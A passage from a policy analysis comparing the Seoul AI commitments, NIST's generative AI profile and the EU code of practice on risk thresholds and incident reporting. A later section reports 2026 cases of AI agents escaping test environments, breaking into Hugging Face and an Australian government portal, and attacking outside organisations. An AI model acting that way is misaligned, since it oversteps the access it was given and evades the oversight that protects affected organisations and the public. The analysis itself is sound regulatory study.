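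The UK government's press release went further than the statement, saying countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The statement does not call the thresholds shared, and its terms "plan" and "ambition" are weaker commitments than "agree". China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai had joined the companies' commitments the day before.

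The governments' thresholds would also have served a different purpose from the companies'. In the same release, British technology secretary Michelle Donelan said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. A shared definition of severe risk would have shown which models needed safeguards, but not how much risk could remain after companies had added them.

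The ministers did name two kinds of dangerous ability: a model could give non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, meaningful help in developing or using chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not name cyberattacks, so their statement would have offered little guidance on the trial with the 40 novices.

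There is no public sign that the governments agreed on thresholds before the French summit. The EU code, published five months after the summit, refers to no shared threshold in its measure on tiers, even though the EU had joined the statement. In the same month, CSET wrote that acceptable risk thresholds still appeared "almost universally undefined" in companies' practices. The governments may have continued their discussions in private, but they did not give the EU drafters common thresholds to adopt.

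### Why did the drafters leave the line to companies?

The state of the science partly explains why the EU code sets no number for acceptable risk. There was so little agreement on how to measure risk that its drafters had good reason to leave a number out. The Seoul companies had cited the state of the science as a reason for flexibility, and the ministers wanted more empirical data on some risks. The final code lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which suggests that its drafters did not think precise probabilities were always possible.

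But scientific uncertainty doesn't explain why companies should decide how much risk society accepts. That is partly a question of values, which better tests would not settle. Governments set speed limits without knowing exactly how many deaths each limit will cause. The EU chairs could also have defined a common threshold in words. They had already described the danger of models that significantly lower the barriers to cyberattacks, and could have required every company to treat that ability as a risk tier. The code's preamble also calls for precaution where data are incomplete, which is an argument against leaving the decision to the company that profits from a release.

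Lack of time is a good explanation for the first draft, because the chairs admitted they had too little for detailed proposals. It is less convincing for the final version, because by then the chairs had worked out the safety margin and a firm rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk. Keeping the second draft's sentence about AI Office guidance would have taken no extra time. Setting a common threshold would have taken longer, since companies and governments disagreed about much simpler matters, but the chairs could have left that work to the AI Office.

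Companies had an interest in setting their own limits. CSET warns that commercial interests could make a company less cautious when it decides how much risk to impose on others. All the original Seoul signatories accepted an arrangement that let them make that decision themselves. Providers of the largest models had also objected to anything in the EU code that resembled approval before release, and a threshold set by the AI Office would have brought the code closer to that.

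There is no direct evidence, however, that companies had the common scale removed. It disappeared between December 2024 and July 2025, and the chairs did not explain why in either their letter introducing the third draft or their statement on the final text. Companies may also have disagreed with each other, since a cautious developer could benefit from a common line that stopped competitors from gaining an advantage by accepting more risk. The text also became stricter in ways that companies probably did not want. For example, a rule that a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable replaced criteria that "inform" the decision.

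The AI Office may have had its own reasons to avoid deciding how much risk is too much. If it set a limit and a model within that limit later helped someone cause a disaster, the public would hold the Office partly responsible. This is speculation, but it would explain why companies did not need to persuade the Office to leave the choice to them.

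## Why do the incident-reporting provisions differ so much?

The EU code gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The Seoul commitments contain no duty to report incidents, and NIST only suggests that organisations plan how they would disclose them. The three texts differ more on incident reporting than on evaluations and risk thresholds, which they all at least address.

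### The choices behind a reporting rule

Suppose a contractor uses an AI model to write control software for a water company, and an error in the code cuts off a city's water for two days. A reporting rule must specify whether this counts as an incident. That depends partly on how directly the model must have caused the harm, since the contractor should have checked the code. The rule must also specify how soon the developer should report it and to whom, such as a regulator, its other customers or the public. An early report lets others check their own systems, but the developer may not yet know what went wrong.

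The rule should also state what happens after a company reports an incident. A regulator might order a correction, share the lesson or impose a fine, though companies that fear a fine may not report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and lists seven such choices, including whether people can report anonymously.

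Another of the seven is whether to cover "near misses", in which harm almost occurred. If the contractor had found the error an hour before installing the software, nobody would have lost water, but the developer could have learned the same lesson. However, near misses are harder to define than accidents and probably far more common, so a broad duty to report them could produce many reports of little value.

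### From open questions to a definition

The AI Act had already settled some of these choices. Article 55 requires serious incidents to be reported to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay".

The Act also defines a serious incident, but for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not for the models inside them. It means an event that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

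- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs asked participants whether to use this definition or write another one for models. They also asked when a model should count as having indirectly led to an incident.

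| Version | What counts as a serious incident | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | an open question | companies report them |
| Second draft | the AI Act's definition | companies are "encouraged" to report them |
| Third draft | the AI Act's definition, by default | companies include known ones when they report a similar incident |
| Final code | the AI Act's definition, with a deadline for cybersecurity breaches added | companies include data on them if connected to the incident |

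The first draft's main commitment covered only serious incidents, but a more detailed clause below it added near misses. In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues noted this inconsistency and resolved it by making near-miss reports optional. They did not say that anyone had asked for this change. According to their summary, respondents liked the commitment but wanted to know what a serious incident was and how companies would identify and report one.

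The second draft answered most of these questions. It used the Act's definition unless the AI Office issued other guidance, and it listed what a report should contain, including the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. Companies would investigate any suspicion that their model was involved in an incident, and report the incident once they had confirmed that it was. They could focus on incidents that were "more feasible to identify", and the examples included deaths and damage to property but not breaches of fundamental rights.

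Providers seem to have had few objections to this version. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* criticised many other provisions but did not object to reporting serious incidents. It even suggested that, after releasing a model, companies could receive and investigate reports from businesses that use it or build on it, instead of monitoring those uses themselves.

Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company reporting a serious incident would also have to report any similar near misses it knew of. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the chairs to make this voluntary, arguing that the scope was unclear and that the AI Act covered only confirmed incidents. The reporting duty in Article 55 does mention only serious incidents, but the article also requires companies to assess and reduce systemic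 risks, and a near miss is good evidence of such a risk.

The industry paper proposed removing the near-miss wording, but the drafters only narrowed it. The final chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". When companies report an incident, they include patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably connect to it, such as data on near misses. A near miss without a later incident needs no incident report, but it is one of the grounds for updating the model's safety report. The AI Office receives the updated report within five business days of the company approving it. However, the company only has to complete the update in "a reasonable amount of time", so the Office could learn of a near miss much later than of a serious incident.

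Civil society's published criticism of the third draft focused instead on fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to the working group responsible for incident reporting, warned that the draft was moving away from transparency and the protection of these rights, and CDT also concentrated on them. The final code sets a deadline for reporting breaches of fundamental rights, which the second draft had left out of its priorities. That fits what these groups wanted, but it also follows from the Act's definition of a serious incident.

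Later drafts dropped an early-warning duty from the first draft, under which a company would have notified the AI Office if it had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". The second draft still mentioned such notifications in an introductory sentence but had no measure for them, and the third draft's commitment on notifications left them out. The chairs had asked participants what would count as a strong reason, so they may have dropped the duty because it was too vague. It would have covered some dangers that an incident-reporting rule covers only after someone has been harmed.

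### The deadlines

In the second draft, companies were to judge "undue delay" by how serious the incident was, whether it was continuing and whether outsiders could respond. The chairs later added deadlines in days. These deadlines closely resemble the ones in Article 73 of the Act for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software.

| Harm | EU code | Article 73, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
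| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | no separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out most of the Article 73 deadlines, and *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)*, an online compliance guide, gives the infrastructure deadline. The chairs almost certainly used Article 73 as a model, since three of the code's four time limits match it. The five-day limit is their clearest addition. The code is more lenient than Article 73 about widespread breaches of fundamental rights, for which it sets no shorter deadline.

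The reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. That moment can be hard to date because, as the compliance guide points out about Article 73, awareness develops gradually. A customer reports something odd, engineers investigate, and a possible link to the model emerges later. The final code reduces the room for delay by requiring a report when the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", whereas the second draft would have let it wait for confirmation. But the final code also allows for unspecified "exceptional circumstances" and doesn't define how indirect a model's role can be.

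A company could also avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents. The earlier drafts listed reviews of police reports, news and social media as examples of how to find incidents, but the final code requires companies to review such sources. Companies must also tell users and other businesses about direct reporting channels, "if available". The Future of Life Institute (2025) says this enables outsiders to report through clear channels, which slightly overstates the measure because it does not expressly require a company to create one.

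The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response, while the root cause can follow later. Companies then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep their records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft. That draft also let companies reuse a report made under another law, such as the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, but the final commitment does not.

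These reports may take a lot of work to write. According to the consultancy RSM, the Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. RSM warns that the similar draft template for high-risk systems requires more detail than many businesses could gather within 48 hours without new ways of collecting evidence.

The code leaves the consequences of a report largely to the regulator. The company describes its response and can recommend action to the authorities, but the chapter does not require it to publish the incident report. The second draft stated that reporting was not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission takes the same view, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, although the law firm doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. If the principle does not hold, companies will have a reason to interpret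 "indirectly" narrowly.

### Information sharing at Seoul, disclosure plans at NIST

The closest provision to incident reporting in the Seoul commitments is a promise to work toward information sharing, which Freshfields lists among the best practices that companies affirmed. A company can keep this promise without disclosing an accident. Outsiders who find flaws report them to the company, and the clause on sharing details with home governments sets no deadline and does not define an incident.

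The 16 companies had no common regulator to report to. The hosts could still have asked each company to report serious incidents to its home government. It is unknown whether they considered this.

NIST gave the subject much more attention. The Generative AI Profile suggests that organisations decide what information an incident report should contain, keep records of errors and near misses, and review how they handled each incident. It also advises them to report incidents where existing law requires it, for example under US rules on breaches of health data. NIST's advice on near misses is broader than the EU code's because it applies even when no serious incident has happened.

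The incident-reporting advice in NIST's profile includes no deadline and no central body to receive reports. NIST noted that formal channels for reporting AI incidents did not yet exist. Leung (2026), in *Generative AI Incident Disclosure and Content Provenance*, writes that the profile "requires" policies on disclosure and on reviews after an incident, although NIST lists both as suggested actions. Leung advises deciding before an incident whom to notify and what to disclose, which a company following NIST would have to work out for itself.

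### Stolen weights

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a company's most capable model on day 0, and the company discovers the theft on day 10. The thieves later use the model in an attack that permanently damages the control systems of a power grid.

| Day | What happens | Due to the AI Office under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thieves copy the weights | nothing yet |
| 10 | The company discovers the theft | the five-day period starts |
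| 15 | | first report on the theft |
| 43 | The theft is still unresolved | first update |
| 52 | The company learns that its model was used against the grid | the two-day period starts |
| 54 | | first report on the grid attack |
| 71 | The theft is still unresolved | second update |
| 90 | The company finishes its corrective measures for the theft | the 60-day period starts |
| 150 | | final report on the theft |

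The company sends the same reports to national authorities where applicable. The grid attack needs its own updates and final report. The company cannot get the weights back, but the theft still counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the resulting risks. The company therefore has considerable influence over when the updates end.

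Adding an item to a list borrowed from a law can create ambiguity. The code's measure on deadlines expressly names the theft of weights, but the Act's list of harms does not mention it, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations. A company could therefore argue that it has no obligation until day 52, although the argument is weak because the measure is explicit and losing the weights could count as serious harm to property.

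Under the Seoul commitments, the company does not have to report to anyone on any of these days. It could tell its home government on day 10, after the grid attack, or never. It has promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, so the theft might embarrass it, but only if the public finds out.

A company following NIST's guidance would carry out its existing disclosure plan. If the plan promised to warn customers within a week, the company would have to tell them by day 17. It would later review its response and correct the plan. A company without a plan would have ignored NIST's suggestion to make one, but it would not have broken a commitment. Whichever of the three texts a company followed, other laws or contracts might still require it to report the incident.

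### The law or the working group?

Most of the difference comes from the AI Act, which supplied the duty to report, the recipient, the definition of a serious incident and, through Article 73, most of the deadlines. The drafters at Seoul and NIST had no comparable law to add detail to.

The differences may instead arise because the EU gave governance, including incident reporting, its own working group. The Seoul procedure had no known equivalent, but NIST's did. Incident disclosure was one of only four topics for NIST's group, while the EU group also dealt with company management and whistleblowers. NIST's group may help explain why the profile has so much advice on incidents, but the profile sets no deadline or duty to report.

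A better test is to compare the EU group's provisions on incident reporting with those on whistleblower protection, which the same three drafters handled on the same timetable. Between the second draft and the final code, the rules on incidents became firmer while whistleblower protection became weaker. Article 55 of the Act covers incidents but not whistleblowers. Companies may also have objected less to reporting incidents, which would weaken the comparison, but they had less to gain from objecting because the Act would require them to report incidents even if they refused to sign.

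The law was the same in December 2024, when the draft had no deadlines in days, so it can't fully explain the difference. The chairs chose to add deadlines, include stolen weights and require reports based on reasonable suspicion. Article 73 made the deadlines easier to add because it contained figures that EU lawmakers had already accepted for other AI systems. The Act offered no such figures for risk thresholds, which the chairs left to companies.

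## Did companies behave differently under the three texts?

By December 2026, the Seoul commitments had been in place for two and a half years and the EU code for 17 months. It is hard to attribute changes in companies' behaviour to either text, because the leading developers fall under both. OpenAI, for example, made the Seoul commitments, signed the EU code and can use NIST's profile. If it tests a model for weapons risks, it may be following any of the three, or a policy it would have had anyway.

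### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The easiest Seoul promise to check is that each company would publish a safety framework by February 2025. Only three of the original 16 companies had a detailed one before the summit. In December 2025, METR listed published policies from ten of the original 16, plus Magic and NVIDIA. Seven of those ten (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) had therefore published theirs since Seoul.

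The timing is consistent with companies writing frameworks because they had promised to in Seoul, but the EU code gave them another reason. Its first draft came out three months before the Seoul deadline and already called for a framework. METR's list dates from ten months after the deadline, so it doesn't show which companies met it. Six of the original signatories were not on the list, and those that were could have set lenient thresholds and changed little in practice.

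There is no comparable record of companies following NIST's profile, because a developer can adopt one of its suggestions without mentioning NIST. Much of the testing it suggests also appears in the frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. Better evidence of the profile's influence would be a company's statement that it changed a practice because of NIST, or a contract in which a customer required the actions the profile suggests.

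### Who signed the EU code?

The European Commission's September 2026 list names 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave the number as 26 on 1 August 2025. Accexible, for example, was on the list in April 2026 but not in September, and the Commission's page gives no reason. None of the large developers that signed at the start has left.

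Eight of the 16 original Seoul companies signed the full EU code, and xAI signed part of it. Meta, Inflection AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai did not sign. Some of these seven may not offer a model in the EU that the code covers, so their absence is not necessarily a refusal.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its criticism of the second draft explains its general opposition, but not which clauses of the final text it couldn't accept. Meta evidently did not object to having a safety framework, because it published one after Seoul. The copyright rules alone need not have stopped it from signing, since xAI avoided them by signing only one chapter. The largest difference between the framework Meta accepted and the code it rejected is that the code gives a regulator a detailed standard for judging the company's work. That may have been why Meta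 refused, though it could also have doubted that the Commission would accept a partial signature.

Companies also had reasons to sign that had little to do with the code's content. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta can still change its mind and sign, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

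### Did the code ask for anything new?

If companies already did most of what the code required, signing would have changed little. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure under the draft's 16 safety commitments, the researchers looked for related passages in documents such as safety frameworks and model cards, which describe a model and its test results. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

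This weakens the industry complaint that the code was out of touch with practice. But a relevant passage can describe much less than a measure requires. For example, if a company wrote that it sometimes invites outside testers, that would be a precedent for external evaluation, but not for a duty to arrange it before every release. A measure with precedents at five companies could also be new to most of the others. Stelling and colleagues compared documents, not conduct, and did not judge whether companies complied with the law.

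The precedents are also not independent of the other texts. Several companies wrote their frameworks after promising at Seoul to do so, and some wrote theirs while the EU code's chairs were publishing drafts. The study came out on 11 July 2025, one day after the final code, so it does not cover the changes made in the last round.

For the leading developers, the code probably added few entirely new practices, but it made existing ones harder to abandon. A company that uses outside testers voluntarily can stop when a release is running late, but a signatory has to qualify for one of the code's exceptions and explain why to the AI Office. This may be why companies objected to measures that resembled their own published policies.

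### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. It can now fine companies, evaluate their models and restrict the models' access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

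During the year without enforcement, every provider was legally required to publish a summary of its training data using a mandatory template, whether or not it had signed the code. Many published only basic information or nothing at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This patchy compliance with a legal duty is a reason to doubt that firm wording alone made companies follow the voluntary code, although training data is commercially sensitive and companies may have been more willing to comply on safety.

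The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that they went to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to all, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. The Commission asked about four subjects:

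- how companies prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and fine the company if it still doesn't answer.

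External evaluation was among the provisions industry had most wanted to make optional. The Commission's question shows that it takes the subject seriously, but it has not published the answers, so the question does not show whether companies have given evaluators adequate access.

### Agents that left their test environments

After two incidents in the summer of 2026, the Commission had more specific questions. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, were responsible and had acted in unexpected ways during an internal evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

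Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) cites in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

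*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations may follow in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the full code, so signing did not prevent the incidents or spare the companies difficult questions. Nobody can tell whether they would have had more incidents without the code.

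Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models were undergoing tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The duties in Article 55 also begin only when a company puts a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that it never released. But Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased, so Article 55 may still apply to part of the incident.

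The breaches also support Torchio and Goodger's criticism that the code lacks measures for unreleased models. The chairs had dropped the second draft's requirement to assess risks before using a model internally. Such an assessment might not have predicted the agents' escape, but the requirement would have given the Commission a clearer commitment to hold the two companies to.

### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

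OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents.

The case of RubyGems, an online software registry, is harder to judge. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May, partly by looking for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had discussed the incident with the AI Office but had filed no formal report by 18 September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, but that reading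 is reasonable if OpenAI's account of what the agents did is correct.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while The Next Web cites the Commission as saying that it had. OpenAI may have filed the report between the two articles. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline in the code would have applied. Reporting such an incident would go beyond the strictest reading of the text. The Commission had publicly warned developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously, which may have influenced OpenAI as much as the code's wording did.

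Under any reporting rule, a regulator mostly learns about what the company notices and chooses to classify as serious. The RubyGems incident illustrates this weakness, because outsiders discovered it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations and several researchers and MEPs ask the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise argues that the Act relies heavily on industry to regulate itself and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents.

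### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

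| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and senior officials, including the prime minister's office, learned of the incident only nine days later. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will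 do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that it should have handled its response better.

The texts probably did not require OpenAI to report this breach, and none of them required it to tell Australia.

| Text | Status in June 2026 | Duty to report the breach? | Who would receive a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | OpenAI had made them | no | home government, "as appropriate" |
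| NIST profile | available to any company | no | whoever the company's own plan names |
| AI Act, Article 55 | in force, but not yet enforceable | doubtful | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code | OpenAI had signed it | doubtful, though it names cybersecurity breaches | the same |

OpenAI could have kept the breach secret from Australia without breaking the Seoul commitments. Their clause on sharing details with home governments would have applied to the United States, where OpenAI is based. Under NIST's guidance, OpenAI could have decided in advance to notify the owner of any system its agents entered, but it would not have been required to.

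It is unclear whether the EU rules required OpenAI to report the breach. The reporting duty in Article 55 already applied in June, according to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Commission could enforce it by the time OpenAI contacted Services Australia. But on OpenAI's account, the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, a definition that DLA Piper (2025) criticises as vague. The agent was also internal and lacked the safeguards of public models, so OpenAI could argue that no model on the EU market was involved.

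The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better. If it applied and OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, the first report was due on 17 August, 24 days before the email to Services Australia. But that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. The code does not require the office to pass reports on to governments outside the EU, so Australia might not have been told even if OpenAI had complied fully.

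Other laws may also have applied. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, but California adopted a reporting law that September. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its general cybersecurity or privacy rules may have been relevant.

A reporting deadline would also have addressed only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Reporting deadlines normally start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so shortening the first period requires a duty to monitor agents closely, including during internal tests. Services Australia also lost time because the warning arrived in a general inbox. A rule could prevent this by naming a government contact who must receive such reports. The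 Australian government has since set up a taskforce, and it now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

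## Was it the procedure, or the law and politics behind it?

The EU code is the strictest of the three texts on evaluation and incident reporting, and the only one written by independent experts. It is also the only one backed by a binding law, the only one the US government tried to stop, and the last to appear. Any of these last three facts might explain its content, even if the drafting procedure had no effect.

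The table shows what each rival explanation would predict for the EU code, and how well the record fits.

| Explanation | Evaluation | Risk thresholds | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's duties | firm, but no firmer than the Act (fits in part) | loose, because the Act sets no limit (fits) | firm, on the Act's terms (fits) |
| The Commission's power to impose rules | firm (fits) | firm (does not fit) | firm (fits) |
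| Deregulation and US pressure | looser from early 2025 (fits in part) | looser (fits in part) | looser (does not fit) |
| Passage of time | firmer than in earlier texts (fits) | firmer (fits in part) | firmer (fits) |

### The AI Act's duties

The law explains incident reporting best, because the Act supplied most of the rule. It also explains the opposite result on thresholds, because Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain.

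The law explains the code's evaluation requirements less well, because the chairs required external testing that the Act leaves optional. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, gives a reason to expect that the code would leave it optional too. If a regulator enforces voluntary extras as strictly as legal duties, companies lose their incentive to offer any. The analysis therefore proposed a "firewall" between the two, so that a company could promise more than the Act required without risking a penalty for falling short. The chairs instead made external evaluation an ordinary measure that every signatory of the safety chapter must follow unless an exception applies.

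The law by itself cannot explain changes between drafts either, since the relevant articles stayed the same throughout. But the drafters' understanding of them may have changed. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the third draft was late partly because the chairs wanted to make it legally robust. Some of the loosening in March 2025, such as moving discrimination to the optional list, may therefore reflect legal advice that arrived late.

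Politics had also shaped the law. Neither the member states nor the European Parliament had originally proposed codes of practice for general-purpose models. The idea apparently goes back to an informal paper of November 2023, in which Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act in the closed final talks. Three governments that wanted lighter rules had helped create the instrument that the chairs later used to require external testing. The procedure and the politics are therefore harder to treat as separate causes, because the Act had a drafting procedure for codes only as a result of that compromise.

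### The threat of common rules

If the code had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules on every provider. That threat gave companies a reason to take part and to accept clauses they disliked. But it applied to the whole safety chapter, so it should have made the thresholds as firm as the incident deadlines. The threat is a better explanation for why the code exists and why most large developers signed it than for what it contains.

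Companies also had some reason to doubt the threat. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* stresses that the Commission "may" adopt common rules but does not have to. It finds the alternative, giving the code "general validity", just as uncertain, because the Act does not define the term. General validity might make the code binding on companies that never signed, much as the German state can extend a wage agreement to a whole industry, or it might have a much narrower effect. The Commission had not chosen between these readings when the analysis appeared, so a company deciding whether to cooperate could not know what would happen if it refused.

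The threat that the Commission would impose common rules was probably strongest early on, when it still had time to write them. By July 2025 it had three weeks left. The provisions on fundamental rights and on releasing risky models became firmer as the deadline approached. If fear of common rules had driven the content, the text should have become steadily weaker over that period, so the change suggests that something else also shaped it.

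### Brussels and Washington in 2025

The political climate changed during the drafting. Donald Trump won the US election nine days before the first draft appeared and took office a month after the second. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned European leaders against excessive regulation of AI, and Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the code would add no extra burden. The Commission also announced that month that it would withdraw its proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

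Bloomberg reported on 25 April that the US Mission to the EU had written that month to the Commission and several national governments to oppose adopting the code in its current form. By then, the third draft had been out for six weeks and written comments had closed. The letter can therefore explain only changes made in the last, closed round, though the general shift in mood could also have influenced the third draft.

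If this pressure had determined the result, all three kinds of provision should have loosened between the second draft and the final text. Some did:

- **Evaluation:** The chairs dropped the early report on each new model but kept mandatory external testing, which industry had attacked.
- **Thresholds:** The comparable scale for risk tiers disappeared. But a company may now proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, whereas the third draft's criteria merely informed the decision.
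- **Incident reporting:** The final text has deadlines in days and requires a report on reasonable suspicion, both of which are stricter than the second draft.

The pressure may still have kept the chairs from writing stricter clauses. Nobody outside the process can check this, because such clauses would not have appeared in any public draft.

Two of the clearest concessions to companies came before Trump took office. In December 2024, the chairs moved the deadline for safety reports to the day of release and made near-miss reports optional. They said they changed the deadline because providers had objected. They already knew the election result, so the timing does not rule out political influence, but the reason they gave at the time is stronger evidence than the timing.

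Politics and procedure may also have worked together. A government that objects after the last public draft can influence the text only if the drafters keep revising it, and can do so unnoticed only if they revise it in private. The closed round from April to July met both conditions.

NIST's experience suggests that politics can affect a text's survival more than its content. The change of administration did not alter the wording of the Generative AI Profile, but NIST never finalized the guidelines on misuse, which were still in draft at the time.

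### Did later drafters simply know more?

Developers and researchers learned a lot about testing between May 2024 and July 2025. The EU chairs could also consult many more company safety policies than the Seoul negotiators could. An evaluation method that seemed experimental in Seoul might have looked routine a year later. These changes probably explain some of the technical detail in the EU code.

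NIST's profile has far more advice on testing and incidents than the Seoul commitments, but the two texts are only two months apart, so time cannot explain the difference. The EU text became less exact in at least one respect as the chairs learned more. Its second draft had numerical targets for how hard companies should try to bring out a model's abilities, and the final version has none.

The extra year produced better ways of measuring risk but no agreement on thresholds for acceptable risk. Knowledge about tests may simply have grown faster than knowledge about limits, which depend partly on values.

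### What studies of older rulemaking found

US agencies have argued for decades about whether the way they write rules changes the result. Two lines of research examine procedures similar to those compared here.

In "negotiated rulemaking", an agency brings the affected groups together to agree on a rule before it publishes a proposal. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), using the 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. Twelve came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). These took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for EPA rules in general. Opponents challenged six of the 12 (50%) in court, compared with about 26% of the EPA's significant rules.

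Those percentages come from few cases. At the ordinary rate, about three of the 12 rules would have ended up in court, so the difference is three lawsuits. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, and they may have picked unusually contentious ones.

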